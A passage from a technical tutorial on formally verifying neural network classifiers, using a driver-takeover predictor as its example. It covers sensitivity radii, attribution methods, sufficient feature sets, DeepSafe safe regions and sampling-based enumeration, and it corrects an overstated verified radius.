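and runs a query for each wrong label. Bisection on δ then brackets the sensitivity radius δᵢ, which is how far feature i alone can move before the label can change. A small δᵢ means that the network is very sensitive to that feature.

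In the invented network from the first section, "slow" scores max(0, x₁ + x₂) and "fast" scores 2 max(0, x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is the scaled speed and x₂ the scaled length of gaze fixations. The label at (1, 0) is "fast". If only the speed changes, "fast" scores twice as much as "slow" until both reach zero at x₁ = 0, so δ₁ = 1, or 5 mph. If only the fixation length changes, the scores tie at x₂ = 1/3, so δ₂ = 1/3, or 33 milliseconds. In scaled units, the network is three times as sensitive to fixation length as to speed.

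These queries are easy for a verifier because all but one of the inputs are constants. A program could even find the radii of a small network without a verifier. When only one input changes, the graph of each score is made up of straight segments, and the program can follow them from bend to bend until another score overtakes the winning one. For a network the size of the takeover predictor, with hidden layers of 21, 18 and 11 neurons, there are at most 22 × 19 × 12 = 5,016 segments. This method doesn't work when several features change independently.

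### Separate radii for decreases and increases

The radius δᵢ does not show which direction is the dangerous one. In the invented network, the label stays "fast" however much the speed rises or the fixations shorten. Asymmetric sensitivity analysis therefore uses two regions per feature:

decrease: cᵢ − δ ≤ xᵢ ≤ cᵢ
increase: cᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ cᵢ + δ

The largest safe decrease in input i is its downward radius δᵢ⁻, and the largest safe increase is its upward radius δᵢ⁺. For the invented network at (1, 0), the downward radius for speed is 1 and the upward radius for fixations is 1/3. The other two radii are infinite, so a search needs an upper limit, such as the sensor's maximum reading. If the search reaches that limit without finding a counterexample, the radius is at least that large.

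With the other features fixed, the label stays the same everywhere between cᵢ − δᵢ⁻ and cᵢ + δᵢ⁺. The symmetric radius is the smaller of δᵢ⁻ and δᵢ⁺, so finding it doesn't require a third search.

Grese, Pasareanu and Pakdamanian used both kinds of analysis on the takeover predictor. Their paper defines both the downward and upward radii with the two-sided distance |xᵢ − cᵢ|, which would make the radii equal if taken literally. But they report different results for the two directions, so they presumably measured the one-sided regions given here.

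### What the takeover predictor is sensitive to

The team found that the network was most sensitive to ManualWheel and least sensitive to FixationX. Judging by their names, these inputs are the driver's own steering and the horizontal position of the driver's gaze. Steering plausibly matters because a driver who is already moving the wheel is probably about to take over. Gaze may still matter despite the low sensitivity to FixationX, because the network has other eye-tracking inputs that may carry similar information.

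More surprisingly, the asymmetric analysis showed that the network was more sensitive to negative changes in CurrentWheel, apparently the steering wheel's position, than to positive ones. Grese and his colleagues attribute this to the simulator, where obstacles always stood on the right. Drivers therefore always had to steer around them in the same direction, and the network's predictions came to depend on that direction.

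If this is right, the network has learned a pattern from the experiment that would not hold on a road with hazards on both sides. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the problem, because test recordings from the same simulator also have obstacles on the right. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The team could test it, for example, by recording drives with obstacles on both sides, retraining the network and checking whether the asymmetry disappears.

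The analysis took 36.4 seconds per feature and 15.7 minutes per input. For 2,500 inputs, that is about 27 days on one machine, but the searches are independent, so they can run on many machines at once. Each single-feature search is about eight times as fast as the search for the joint local radius, but each input needs 25 of them.

A ranking of features also depends on how the engineer combines the results from different inputs. Suppose feature A has a radius of 0.01 at one input in ten and 1 at the rest, while feature B has a radius of 0.3 everywhere. Sensor noise of 0.05 could change the label only through A, but the mean radius is 0.901 for A and 0.3 for B, which makes B look more sensitive. As with the joint radius, the engineer can limit the searches to a single wrong label, such as "fast" for a slow driver.

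### Why single-feature radii do not give a joint guarantee

Suppose that the winning label leads by 1, and that changes d₁, d₂ and d₃ in three features reduce the lead as follows:

lead = 1 − 4d₁ − 4d₂ − 2d₃

Changing one feature at a time gives radii of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. These radii do not apply when the features change together. If all three move by 0.2, the lead becomes 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.4 = −1 and the label changes. The joint radius is 1/(4 + 4 + 2) = 0.1.

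For a lead that is linear like this one, the radii are related by

1/ε* = 1/δ₁ + 1/δ₂ + 1/δ₃ + …

The invented network follows this rule at (1, 0), where the single radii of 1 and 1/3 give a joint radius of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. If 25 features each had a radius of 0.5, the joint radius would be only 0.02.

The rule fails for networks in general, because ReLUs can switch on along the way. Take two features that can each change by at most 1, with

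lead = 0.5 − ReLU(d₁ + d₂ − 1)

If either d₁ or d₂ is zero, d₁ + d₂ − 1 is never positive, so the ReLU gives zero and the lead stays at 0.5. A single-feature analysis would therefore show no effect from either feature anywhere in its range. But if both change by 1, the ReLU gives 1, the lead falls to −0.5 and the label changes. The scores tie when both change by 0.75.

The joint radius can't exceed the smallest single-feature radius. A tiny δᵢ therefore proves that the network isn't robust at that input, but even 25 large ones don't prove that it is robust to combined changes. Testing pairs of features would catch the ReLU example, but 25 features form 300 pairs, which would take about three hours per input even if each search were as fast as a single-feature one. Testing groups of three would take longer still, because there are 2,300 of them.

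### Scaling and correlated features

Which feature appears to matter more depends on the units used to compare them. Suppose the label changes if the speed moves by 2 mph or the fixations by 60 milliseconds. Dividing these radii by standard deviations of 5 mph and 100 milliseconds gives 0.4 and 0.6, so speed appears to matter more. Another common scaling divides by each feature's full range. If the ranges are 40 mph and 2,000 milliseconds, the scaled radii are 0.05 and 0.03, and fixations appear to matter more.

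To decide which sensor to improve, it makes more sense to divide each radius by that sensor's error. With the hypothetical errors from the previous section, 0.5 mph for speed and 8 milliseconds for fixation, speed has the smaller safety margin, because its reading could be wrong by only four times its usual error before the label changed, compared with 7.5 times for the fixation reading.

Standard scaling can be particularly misleading for a feature that is nearly always zero. Suppose a driver's steering input is zero in 99% of readings and 10 degrees in the other 1%. Its standard deviation is about 1 degree, so an ordinary 10-degree movement becomes a change of about ten scaled units. The takeover results don't show whether ManualWheel is nearly always zero, so anyone interpreting its radius should check.

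Correlated features cause a different problem, because moving one alone may describe an impossible situation. When a car drifts 10 centimetres to the left, its distance from the left edge of the lane falls by 10 centimetres and its distance from the right edge rises by 10. A query that changes only the left distance is about a lane that has become narrower or wider. The engineer can instead link the two features with an equation, which Marabou accepts because it is linear. If xₗ and xᵣ are the scaled distances, cₗ and cᵣ their recorded values, and σₗ and σᵣ their standard deviations, the equation is

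σₗ(xₗ − cₗ) + σᵣ(xᵣ − cᵣ) = 0

The search then measures the sensitivity to the car's position in a lane of constant width.

Correlation between inputs can also make an important quantity look unimportant. If a network's chosen output leads by 1 and a feature has a weight of 4, that feature has a radius of 0.25. If the network instead receives two copies of the feature, each with a weight of 2, each copy has a radius of 0.5 when varied alone, although the quantity matters just as much. A network could appear insensitive to an eye tracker's many overlapping signals for this reason.

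### Gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients

Engineers more often rank features with attribution methods, which score each feature's influence on an output. These methods run much faster than a verifier and work on very large networks, but they measure something different. ISO/IEC (2023), the international standard 24029-2 on assessing the robustness of neural networks, treats stability, sensitivity and relevance as separate properties, each with its own criteria.

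The simplest attribution is the gradient, the slope of a score as one feature changes. In the invented network at (1, 0), "fast" leads by 1, and the slope of this lead is 1 for speed and −3 for fixations. Dividing the lead by the size of each slope gives 1 and 1/3, which are exactly the sensitivity radii. This works because no ReLU changes phase before the scores tie. In the ReLU example, both slopes are zero at the starting point, so the gradient does not show that changing both features together can change the label.

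LIME generates random inputs near the recorded one, runs the network on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to closer inputs. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. In the ReLU example, both attributions are zero if every random change is smaller than 0.5 and positive if the changes are large enough to switch the ReLU on. The result therefore depends on how widely the user spreads the samples.

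SHAP uses Shapley values, a method for dividing a payment fairly among people who worked together. Features start at typical background values and switch to their recorded values one by one. Each feature's share is the average change it causes over all possible orders. Suppose the background is d₁ = d₂ = 0 and the recorded input is d₁ = d₂ = 1, so the ReLU's output rises from 0 to 1. The first feature to switch changes nothing and the second adds 1, so each feature's share is 0.5.

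Integrated Gradients also starts from a baseline input but moves all the features to their recorded values along a straight line. For each feature, it averages the output's slope along the line and multiplies that average by the distance the feature moved. In the example, the slope is 0 for the first half of the line and 1 for the second half, so each feature again receives 0.5.

For both SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the shares add up to the whole change in the output and depend on the baseline. If the baseline were d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1, d₁ would receive the full 1 and d₂ nothing, because only d₁ differs between the baseline and the recorded input.

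The Safe-SCAD project also ran an attribution study on 3,000 samples and tested its feature rankings by dropping features. In such a test, researchers remove the features that a method ranks highest and measure how much the network's accuracy falls. If the ranking is good, removing these features should reduce accuracy more than removing features at random.

A feature-dropping test measures how much a network's accuracy on recorded data depends on a feature, not how sensitive the network is to small changes in it. If two steering signals carry nearly the same information, dropping one and retraining the network may barely reduce accuracy, even though a tiny change in either signal could flip the original network's label. If researchers instead replace the feature with a constant and don't retrain, accuracy may fall partly because the constant creates combinations of inputs that no real drive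 would produce.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in an output comes from each feature over a whole population of inputs. The first-order index of feature i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

where E[f | xᵢ] is the average output for a given value of xᵢ. The output f has to be a number, such as the lead of one score over another.

Suppose d₁ and d₂ in the ReLU example vary independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. For a given d₁, the average of ReLU(d₁ + d₂ − 1) is d₁²/2. The variance of this average is 1/45 and the variance of the output is 1/18, so the first-order index of d₁ is their ratio, 0.4. By symmetry, the index of d₂ is also 0.4. The remaining 0.2 of the output's variance comes from interaction, meaning variation that depends on the combination of the two features.

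Sobol indices can reveal joint effects that single-feature radii miss. But they describe average behaviour, so a feature that flips the label only in one rare situation will have an index close to zero, however dangerous that situation is. The indices also require an assumption about how the inputs are distributed, and the variance divides simply into separate shares only if the features are independent, which steering and lane-position signals are not.

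| Method | Question | Result for the ReLU example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity radius | How far can this feature move alone before the label can change? | Neither changes the label within its range |
| Gradient | How steeply does the score change at this input? | 0 for both at the starting point |
| LIME | Which linear formula fits the network best near this input? | Depends on the spread of the samples |
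| SHAP | What is each feature's average share of the change from typical values? | 0.5 each |
| Integrated Gradients | What is each feature's share along a straight line from the baseline? | 0.5 each |
| Sobol indices | How much of the variation over all inputs comes from each feature? | 0.4 each, 0.2 joint |

### Feature sets that guarantee the label

A formal explanation is a set of features sufficient for the decision. As long as these features keep their recorded values, no change to the others within stated limits can alter the label. A verifier can prove this with queries that fix the chosen features and let all the others vary at once, so the result covers changes to several features together.

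If six of the takeover predictor's 25 features were sufficient for a driver's label, the engineer would know that errors in the other 19, up to the chosen limit, couldn't change that label.

The usual way to find a sufficient set is to start with every feature fixed and release them one at a time. A feature stays free if the queries return UNSAT, but if any query returns SAT, it goes back to its recorded value and stays in the set. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) implements this method with Marabou and gives an example with nine features. The first three can be released without changing the label. Releasing the fourth as well produces a counterexample, so it stays in the set, as do the fifth and the eighth. The final set is {4, 5, 8}, and the other six features can all vary together.

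Each SAT result also gives a counterfactual, a nearby input with a different label. For a driver, it might show that the label would have been "slow" if the fixations had been 30 milliseconds longer and the speed 1.5 mph lower.

The resulting set is minimal: none of its members can be released while the others stay fixed. But there can be several minimal sets, and which one the search finds depends on the order in which it tries to release the features. In the invented network, for the box of size 0.3 around (1, 0), both single-feature radii are larger than 0.3 but the joint radius is only 0.25, so the engineer can release either feature but not both. Releasing speed first gives the sufficient set {fixations}, while releasing fixations first gives {speed}. Both results are correct, but someone who saw only the first might wrongly conclude that speed was irrelevant.

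A minimal set also isn't necessarily the smallest possible. In *VeriX*, Wu and his co-authors try to keep the sets small by releasing the least influential features first. They estimate a feature's influence by setting it to zero or reversing it and measuring the change in the network's score. Their tests used handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 5%, and German traffic signs, with changes of up to 0.5%. They also tried replacing Marabou's full search with bound propagation alone, and compared the results with LIME and with Anchors, a method that looks for a sufficient set by sampling:

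| Method | Digits, pixels | Digits, seconds | Signs, pixels | Signs, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, least influential first | 180.6 | 174.8 | 357.0 | 853.9 |
| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157.5 | 383.5 | 814.2 |
| VeriX, bound propagation only | 330.8 | 106.1 | 385.2 | 858.4 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13.5 | 557.7 | 26.2 |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9.0 | 452.9 | 7.9 |

With bound propagation alone, the sets were larger because the verifier often failed to find a proof. When it finds no proof or a query times out, the feature has to stay fixed, so the set remains sufficient but may contain more features than necessary.

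The team also tested the sets from Anchors by replacing the remaining pixels with parts of other images. Only 37 of 100 sets for digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs preserved the label through all 1,000 replacements per image. VeriX proves that its sets preserve the label, but only under small changes to each pixel, while the test of Anchors replaced whole backgrounds. The results show that sampling can give false confidence, but not how VeriX's sets would do in the same test.

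Formal explanations depend heavily on ε. If ε is smaller than the robustness radius, no change of up to ε can alter the label, so every feature can be left free to vary and the sufficient set is empty. The takeover predictor's mean local radius is 0.0265, so ε = 0.01 would produce many empty sets. If ε is very large, nearly every feature may have to stay fixed. Setting ε from the sensor errors, as with the radii, would be sensible.

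VeriX explains wrong labels the same way as correct ones. If the network labels a slow driver "fast", a sufficient set identifies features that guarantee the mistake, which may help an engineer find its cause.

### How close a set is to the smallest one

Single-feature tests also help in this search, because a feature that can change the label by itself within the permitted range must belong to every sufficient set. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, call such a feature a contrastive singleton. A contrastive pair is two features that can change the label together but not alone, like d₁ and d₂ in the ReLU example. Every sufficient set must include at least one of them.

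Unlike VeriX, their method lets the released features take any value. They illustrate it with a small network that has three inputs, each 0 or 1. At the input (1, 1, 1), the first two features form a minimal set, since neither is sufficient without the other. But the third feature is sufficient by itself, so the smallest set has one member.

The program calculates a lower limit on the size of the smallest set by counting the singletons and adding the fewest other features needed to include one from every pair. If the lower limit is five and the search has found a set of seven, that set is at most 7/5 times as large as the smallest.

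Bassan and Katz ran this method, with Marabou as the verifier, on the 100 digits and 100 pictures of clothing that their networks were least confident about. After an hour per image, the sets were on average at most 1.61 times the smallest possible size for digits and 1.19 times for clothing. For the digits, the sets were also 9.7% smaller than those from an earlier verification method. They also tried to compare the method with LIME and similar techniques, but found that these were fast but very often gave incorrect explanations.

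They also propose grouping related features into bundles and fixing or releasing each bundle together. When they bundled neighbouring pixels, every run finished within the hour, but the sets contained more pixels. For the takeover predictor, the obvious bundles would be the gaze signals, the steering signals and the lane measurements. A result like "the steering and lane bundles are sufficient" would be easier to use than a list of individual features and would depend less on which of several correlated signals the program released first.

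### Reducing the cost

The release procedure needs about 25 checks for the takeover predictor, each with up to four queries. Sensitivity analysis requires more work because it involves searching for a radius for each feature, while the release procedure needs only one decision per feature. The checks get harder as more features become free. For images, the number of checks is also a problem, since a 28 by 28 pixel digit has 784 features.

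Much of the later work tries to reduce the computation this takes. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, a 2024 successor to VeriX, finds smaller sets in less time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses abstraction, working with a simplified version of the network and refining it where necessary. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) and *FAME* (2026) continue this work.

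The program can also save time by freeing a whole group of features at once. If the answer is UNSAT, the entire group can stay free. Otherwise, the program tries a smaller group. Elsaleh and colleagues combined this with their method of storing conflicts between queries and tested it on 1,000 images of traffic signs. Only 70 images produced conflicts that later queries could reuse. For these, the average sufficient set shrank only slightly, from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, but the program often reached a given size sooner. A user can stop the search at any time and keep the smallest sufficient set found so far.

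Finding the smallest set of features is harder in principle than answering a single query. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general networks. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. One reason for the difficulty is that the program has to choose a set of features and also prove that no values of the other features can change the label.

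The problem is much easier if the features do not interact. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the networks' outputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses this structure to find the smallest sufficient sets, and the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of features.

In the linear example, the program can find the smallest sufficient set of features without trying any combinations. It measures each feature's effect separately, sorts the effects and fixes the features with the largest ones first. The lead is 1 and the weights are 4, 4 and 2, so changing each feature by up to 0.2 can reduce the lead by up to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. Fixing any one feature still leaves a possible reduction of at least 1.2, which is enough to change the label. Fixing the two with the largest effects leaves only 0.4, so the smallest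 sufficient set has two features.

The takeover predictor is an ordinary network, so this shortcut doesn't apply to it. An additive version would be easier to explain, but it could not represent interactions between features. A long glance away from the road, for example, would change each score by the same amount whether or not the driver was holding the wheel.

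## Building larger safe regions

A robustness radius defines a box around one recorded input, and for the takeover predictor most of these boxes are tiny. But many recorded inputs are similar, and a good network should usually give similar drivers the same label. If engineers group similar inputs and centre a box on each group, one proof may cover a much larger region.

Gopinath, Katz and colleagues proposed this method in *DeepSafe* (2017) and tested it with Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor. Corina Pasareanu, a member of that team, later worked with John Grese and Erfan Pakdamanian to apply the method to the takeover predictor.

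### Grouping inputs that share a label

DeepSafe begins with all the inputs whose correct labels are known and groups them with a modified version of k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Ordinary k-means divides points into k clusters as follows:

1. Pick k random starting points, called centroids.
2. Assign each data point to the nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average of its points.
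4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes cluster.

Ordinary k-means ignores the labels, so fast and slow drivers can end up in the same cluster. Label-guided k-means sets k to the number of different labels and then checks each cluster. If a cluster contains several labels, the program runs k-means again on that cluster alone, with k set to the number of labels in it. It stops when every cluster has a single label.

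Suppose six drivers are measured on one feature. Those at 0, 1 and 2.2 are fast, and those at 3, 8 and 9 are slow. The first round gives the clusters {0, 1, 2.2, 3} and {8, 9}. The second cluster contains only slow drivers, so it is finished. The first splits into {0, 1} and {2.2, 3}. The mixed pair then splits into {2.2} and {3}, so the two drivers nearest the border between the labels each end up alone.

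Gopinath and colleagues then centre a candidate region on each cluster's centroid and set its radius to the members' average distance from the centroid. They do not use the distance to the farthest member because data may be sparse near the edge of a cluster, where the correct label could change. They also rank the clusters by density, the number of points divided by the average distance, and ignore the sparse ones.

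Finally, the verifier runs one query for each wrong label. The team starts with the label with the second-highest score at the centroid, because it is the most likely to produce a counterexample, and Reluplex usually finds counterexamples faster than it completes proofs. A region can be safe against some wrong labels even if the queries for the others fail.

DeepSafe has an advantage over local robustness because it takes the label from the data instead of from the network itself, so a network that mislabels a whole group of drivers fails the check.

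However, the method assumes that the cluster's label is correct for every input in the region, and a verifier can't check that. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2018) describe the inputs in a safe region as guaranteed to be classified correctly, but this is true only if the assumption holds. In the 2017 version, they acknowledge that the cluster and the network may agree on a wrong label when the data are unrepresentative. This is a concern for a takeover study with 17 drivers, because an eighteenth driver might resemble a group of fast drivers and still react slowly.

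### DeepSafe on aircraft and digits

The team first tried DeepSafe on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, using 2,662,704 labelled inputs with five features each. Clustering gave 7,100 clusters with more than one input and 146 with a single input. Reluplex had 12 hours for each of the 40 densest:

| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Every wrong label ruled out | 18 |
| Some wrong labels ruled out, the rest timed out | 9 |
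| Every query timed out | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

These add up to 36 of the 40 clusters, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the other four. The 40 are less than 1% of the total, and the team chose them because they were dense, so they may have been easier than average.

The network's developers considered some counterexamples unrealistic and suggested fixing three of the five inputs (the intruder's heading and the two speeds) at values typical of the cluster. With these inputs fixed, two of the six clusters had no counterexamples. In the other four, the developers confirmed that the remaining counterexamples were valid but regarded them as minor borderline cases.

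The results for handwritten digits were much worse. The 60,000 images formed 4,524 clusters with several images and 3,029 with one. Reluplex found counterexamples in all ten of the densest clusters, for every wrong label in eight of them and for every wrong label except the least likely in the other two. Each image has 784 features, so even a small region allows an enormous number of combined changes.

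### The takeover predictor's regions

Grese, Pasareanu and Pakdamanian obtained 6,138 clusters with at least ten points each. They discarded 484 and verified regions for the other 5,654, which account for about 88% of the data. Verifying a region took 3.38 minutes on average, which comes to about 13 days on one machine for all 5,654.

That is a success rate of 92%, compared with 45% (18 out of 40) for the aircraft network, but the tests differ. DeepSafe fixes the size of each region in advance and checks whether the network is safe throughout it. For the takeover predictor, the team searched for the largest region around each centroid that Marabou could prove safe, so even a very small region counted as a success. The average verified radius was 0.847, compared with 1.503 for the original clusters.

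The Safe-SCAD project later improved the clustering. The number of single-point clusters fell from more than 9,000 to 5,917, so more of the data belongs to a group that can support a region. The number of unverified regions fell from 464 to 116 with a five-minute time limit. Some of those 116 may still be safe, since a timeout does not mean that the verifier found a counterexample.

A centroid is an average, so it may not resemble any real driver. If a cluster mixes drivers from the left lane (0) and the middle lane (1), its centroid may have a lane value of 0.5, which no car can have. A proof for a small box around that centroid would not apply to any real car. Clustering each lane type separately avoids this.

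### Looking up a region while the car is driving

Searching for a robustness radius takes too long to do while a car is moving, but the car could use regions that engineers verified in advance. Grese and Pasareanu's *Verification of the learned model*, in guidance published by the University of York, suggests using the regions as run-time "guards", or giving them to a safety controller in a searchable form as a measure of confidence in the network's predictions.

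The car would store the centroid, radius and label of each region. When a new input arrived, a program would calculate its distance from each centroid. If the input was within the radius of one of the regions, the car could treat the network's label as backed by a proof. Otherwise it could choose a more cautious option, such as a longer time budget. Comparing 25 features with 5,654 centroids takes about 141,000 subtractions, which is very little work for an ordinary processor.

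### The verified radius is five times too large

The lookup is only as good as the stored radius, and the radius reported for the takeover predictor is wrong. Marabou's queries covered boxes, in which each feature could change by at most ε. To convert a box into a radius, Grese, Pasareanu and Pakdamanian used the straight-line distance from the centroid to a corner:

r = √(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = √25 × ε = 5ε

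They then claimed that the network gives the same label to every input in the L2 ball of radius r around the centroid. But a ball that reaches the box's corners also contains a lot of space outside the box, and the largest ball that fits inside the box has radius ε.

Dividing the reported radius by five gives the radius that the proofs support:

| | As reported | Supported by the proofs |
|---|---|---|
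| Mean radius | 0.847 | 0.169 |
| Share of the original cluster radius | 56% | 11% |

The corrected figures were calculated from the paper's formula, without new queries. The difference in volume is far greater than the difference in radius. In 25 dimensions, the box fills only about one part in 8.5 million of the claimed ball. A random point in that ball typically has seven or eight of its 25 features outside the limits that Marabou checked.

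With the hypothetical standard deviations used earlier, the average box allows the speed to change by 0.85 mph and the lane position by 4.2 centimetres. The claimed ball allows either to change by five times as much, if nothing else changes.

The lookup may still give the right label for an input outside the box, but not always, as the invented network shows. Its label stays "fast" throughout the box of size 0.24 around (1, 0), whose corners are 0.24 × √2, or about 0.339, from the centre. The point (0.9, 0.31), which represents a car at 44.5 mph with fixations of 431 milliseconds, is outside the box but only 0.326 from the centre. There "slow" scores 1.21 and "fast" scores 1.18. The lookup would therefore report "fast" as proven at a point that the network labels "slow".

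In that example, the car could detect the conflict by running the network on the new input and comparing the labels. It would get no such warning if the new input were just short of the boundary, where the network would still output "fast" but a small sensor error could change the label.

In the York guidance, Grese and Pasareanu repeat the claim that the guarantee covers every input closer to the centroid than the verified radius. No correction seems to have been published.

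Gopinath and colleagues faced a similar mismatch in the original DeepSafe work and handled it properly. They clustered the aircraft data by straight-line (L2) distance, but Reluplex couldn't express an L2 ball, so they verified an L1 ball, the region in which the absolute changes to all the features add up to at most r. This region lies inside the L2 ball of the same radius because the sum of the absolute changes is never smaller than the straight-line distance. They print that inequality the wrong way round, but their conclusion is correct, and they state that a proof holds only for the part of the cluster that was checked. With five features, the L1 ball has about 5% of the L2 ball's volume.

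### Repairing the lookup

The repair is simple and needs no new proofs. The car should store ε, which is the reported radius divided by five, and accept an input x only if

|xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

where c is the centroid. The program should check all the boxes, because the nearest centroid may have a small box while a centroid further away has a larger one that contains the input.

The corrected lookup will probably accept far fewer inputs. It should also allow for sensor error, because a reading just inside a box can come from a true value outside it, where the box's proof doesn't apply. If the reading for feature i can be wrong by eᵢ, the car should accept it only within ε − eᵢ of the centroid. The hypothetical lane camera from earlier had an error of 0.2 in scaled units, which is more than the average ε of 0.169, so a box of average size could not accept any lane reading.

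Separate limits for each feature would help here too, because a cluster of similar drivers may vary widely in speed but hardly at all in lane position. Engineers could start with the smallest box that contains every member of the cluster, widen it to allow for sensor errors, and use Marabou to verify the result. A successful proof would cover all the members. If the proof failed, engineers could shrink the sides of the box or split the cluster.

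Even after the correction, the clusters seem to help. The average ε of 0.169 is more than six times the average local radius of 0.0265 around individual inputs. Part of this difference probably comes from the choice of inputs, since a group of ten or more drivers with the same label is likely to be further from a border between labels than a typical driver. The reported 0.847 is a distance to a corner, while 0.0265 is a distance to a side, so the ratio of 32 between them overstates the improvement.

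### Searching for every safe area

Clustering can find safe regions only where there are data. Another approach is to search a whole range of inputs for all the parts where a property holds. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024) call this the AllDNN-Verification problem in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*.

An ordinary verifier can in principle solve this problem by repeated splitting. If a box contains both safe and unsafe inputs, the verifier cuts it in half and checks each half, continuing until every box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially, and each one requires its own queries. Marzari and colleagues show that the problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a set of conditions on true-or-false variables. Counting all the solutions is generally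 believed to be much harder than finding one.

Their method, ε-ProVe, replaces the queries with random samples. The program tests n random inputs from a box. If all are safe, it records the box as safe, and if all are unsafe, it records the box as unsafe. Otherwise it halves the box and repeats the test on each part, down to a minimum size. The guarantee comes from a formula that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942:

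α = 1 − Rⁿ

Here α is the confidence that at least a fraction R of the box is safe, given that all n samples were safe. For R = 99.5% and α = 99.9%, a single box needs 1,379 samples. The team used 3,500 per box so that the same confidence would apply to up to 10,000 boxes together.

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Safe share found | Time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 0.4 s | 79.1%, exact, 234 min |
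| Second small test network | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 0.3 s | 44.46%, exact, 196 min |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 60.6 s | 67.59%, sampled |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 26.9 s | 99.25%, sampled |

The speed is impressive, and the navigation network has nearly as many inputs as the takeover predictor. In two further tests, ε-ProVe reported that the whole range was safe, and a conventional verifier confirmed both results.

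But up to 0.5% of the volume of a "safe" box from ε-ProVe can be unsafe with these settings. The invented network gives the wrong label in about 0.009% of the area of the box of size 0.253 around (1, 0). A verifier would return SAT, but 3,500 random samples would miss the unsafe corner 72% of the time. Engineers may not want to accept this risk if labelling a slow driver "fast" could cause a crash.

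Marzari and colleagues also prove that ε-ProVe finds a certain share of the total safe area, but this guarantee is of little use for networks with many inputs. It requires

R > 1 − wᵈ

where d is the number of features and w is the smallest permitted side of a box, as a share of each feature's range. With 25 features and R = 99.5%, w would have to be at least 0.81, so the program couldn't halve a single side. The limit on unsafe inputs within each box doesn't depend on this condition.

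Engineers could combine the two approaches by using samples to propose boxes and Marabou to verify them. DeepSafe already uses k-means this way, only to suggest which regions to check.

### Preimages

Other researchers describe the same task as computing a preimage, the set of all inputs that a network maps to a chosen set of outputs. For example, the preimage of "fast" is every input the network labels "fast". Computing the exact preimage is usually impractical, so they look for an under-approximation, a simpler region that lies entirely inside it.

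*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) uses linear bounds like those in DeepPoly and CROWN. A verifier normally uses such bounds to find the lowest value that an output can take in a box. But the lower bound is a formula in the inputs, and the output must be positive wherever in the box that formula is positive. So even if the property fails somewhere in the box, the method can keep the part where the formula guarantees it.

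In the invented network, both ReLUs are active throughout the square where x₁ runs from 0.5 to 1.5 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5, so the score for "fast" exceeds the score for "slow" by exactly x₁ − 3x₂. The preimage of "fast" in this square is the part where x₁ > 3x₂, which is 83% of the area. The largest box centered on (1, 0) that keeps the label extends 0.25 in each direction. It covers only 30% of the preimage because its sides are parallel to the axes, while the boundary between the labels is slanted.

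The bounds are looser in larger networks, so the program has to split the input range many times. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods with strict guarantees still scale badly for this reason. The regions these methods return are proved, but the methods also have to use sampling to estimate how much of the preimage those regions cover.

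RF-ProVe, an alternative to ε-ProVe, trains a set of decision trees on random inputs labelled by the network. Each tree divides the input range into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps those in which every training example has the desired output. If a box has too few samples for Wilks's formula, it draws more, and it discards the box if any new sample fails. The main aim is to describe the preimage with fewer boxes than ε-ProVe, which can produce so many that it runs out of memory. The guarantee is still statistical, so a small part of the returned area may not give the desired output.

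Enumeration can also help with retraining. An ordinary verifier returns one counterexample at a time, while an enumeration method can return whole regions where a property fails. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses such a method to train safety certificates, which are networks whose outputs serve as evidence that a controlled system stays safe. A certificate is valid only if no input violates its conditions. Finding more of the violating inputs in each round of training reduces the number of rounds needed.

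### Covering the data and covering the input space

ε-ProVe reports safe shares by volume, while the 88% for the takeover predictor is a share of recorded data. Neither figure measures how often a real driver would fall inside a verified region.

Fewer than 88% of the recorded points may lie inside a verified region, because a point can belong to a cluster that has a verified region and still lie outside that region. On average, the corners of the verified boxes are 0.847 from their centroids, while the original clusters have a radius of 1.503. Any cluster member more than 0.847 from the centroid of an average box must be outside it, and many closer members may be too. Applying the corrected membership test to every recorded point would give the true share.

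The verified regions, like the boxes around single inputs, occupy a tiny share of the input space by volume. If they were all of average size, the 5,654 regions together would fill at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the region within one standard deviation of the average in every feature. Real drives occupy little of that region, so a low share is not necessarily bad. Even a safe share of 97% for an aircraft network could leave out situations that occur on many flights, because the measure weights every combination of inputs equally.

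Similar readings can also make data coverage look better than it is. If the researchers treated consecutive simulator readings as separate points, a cluster of ten could come from a small fraction of a second of one person's drive.

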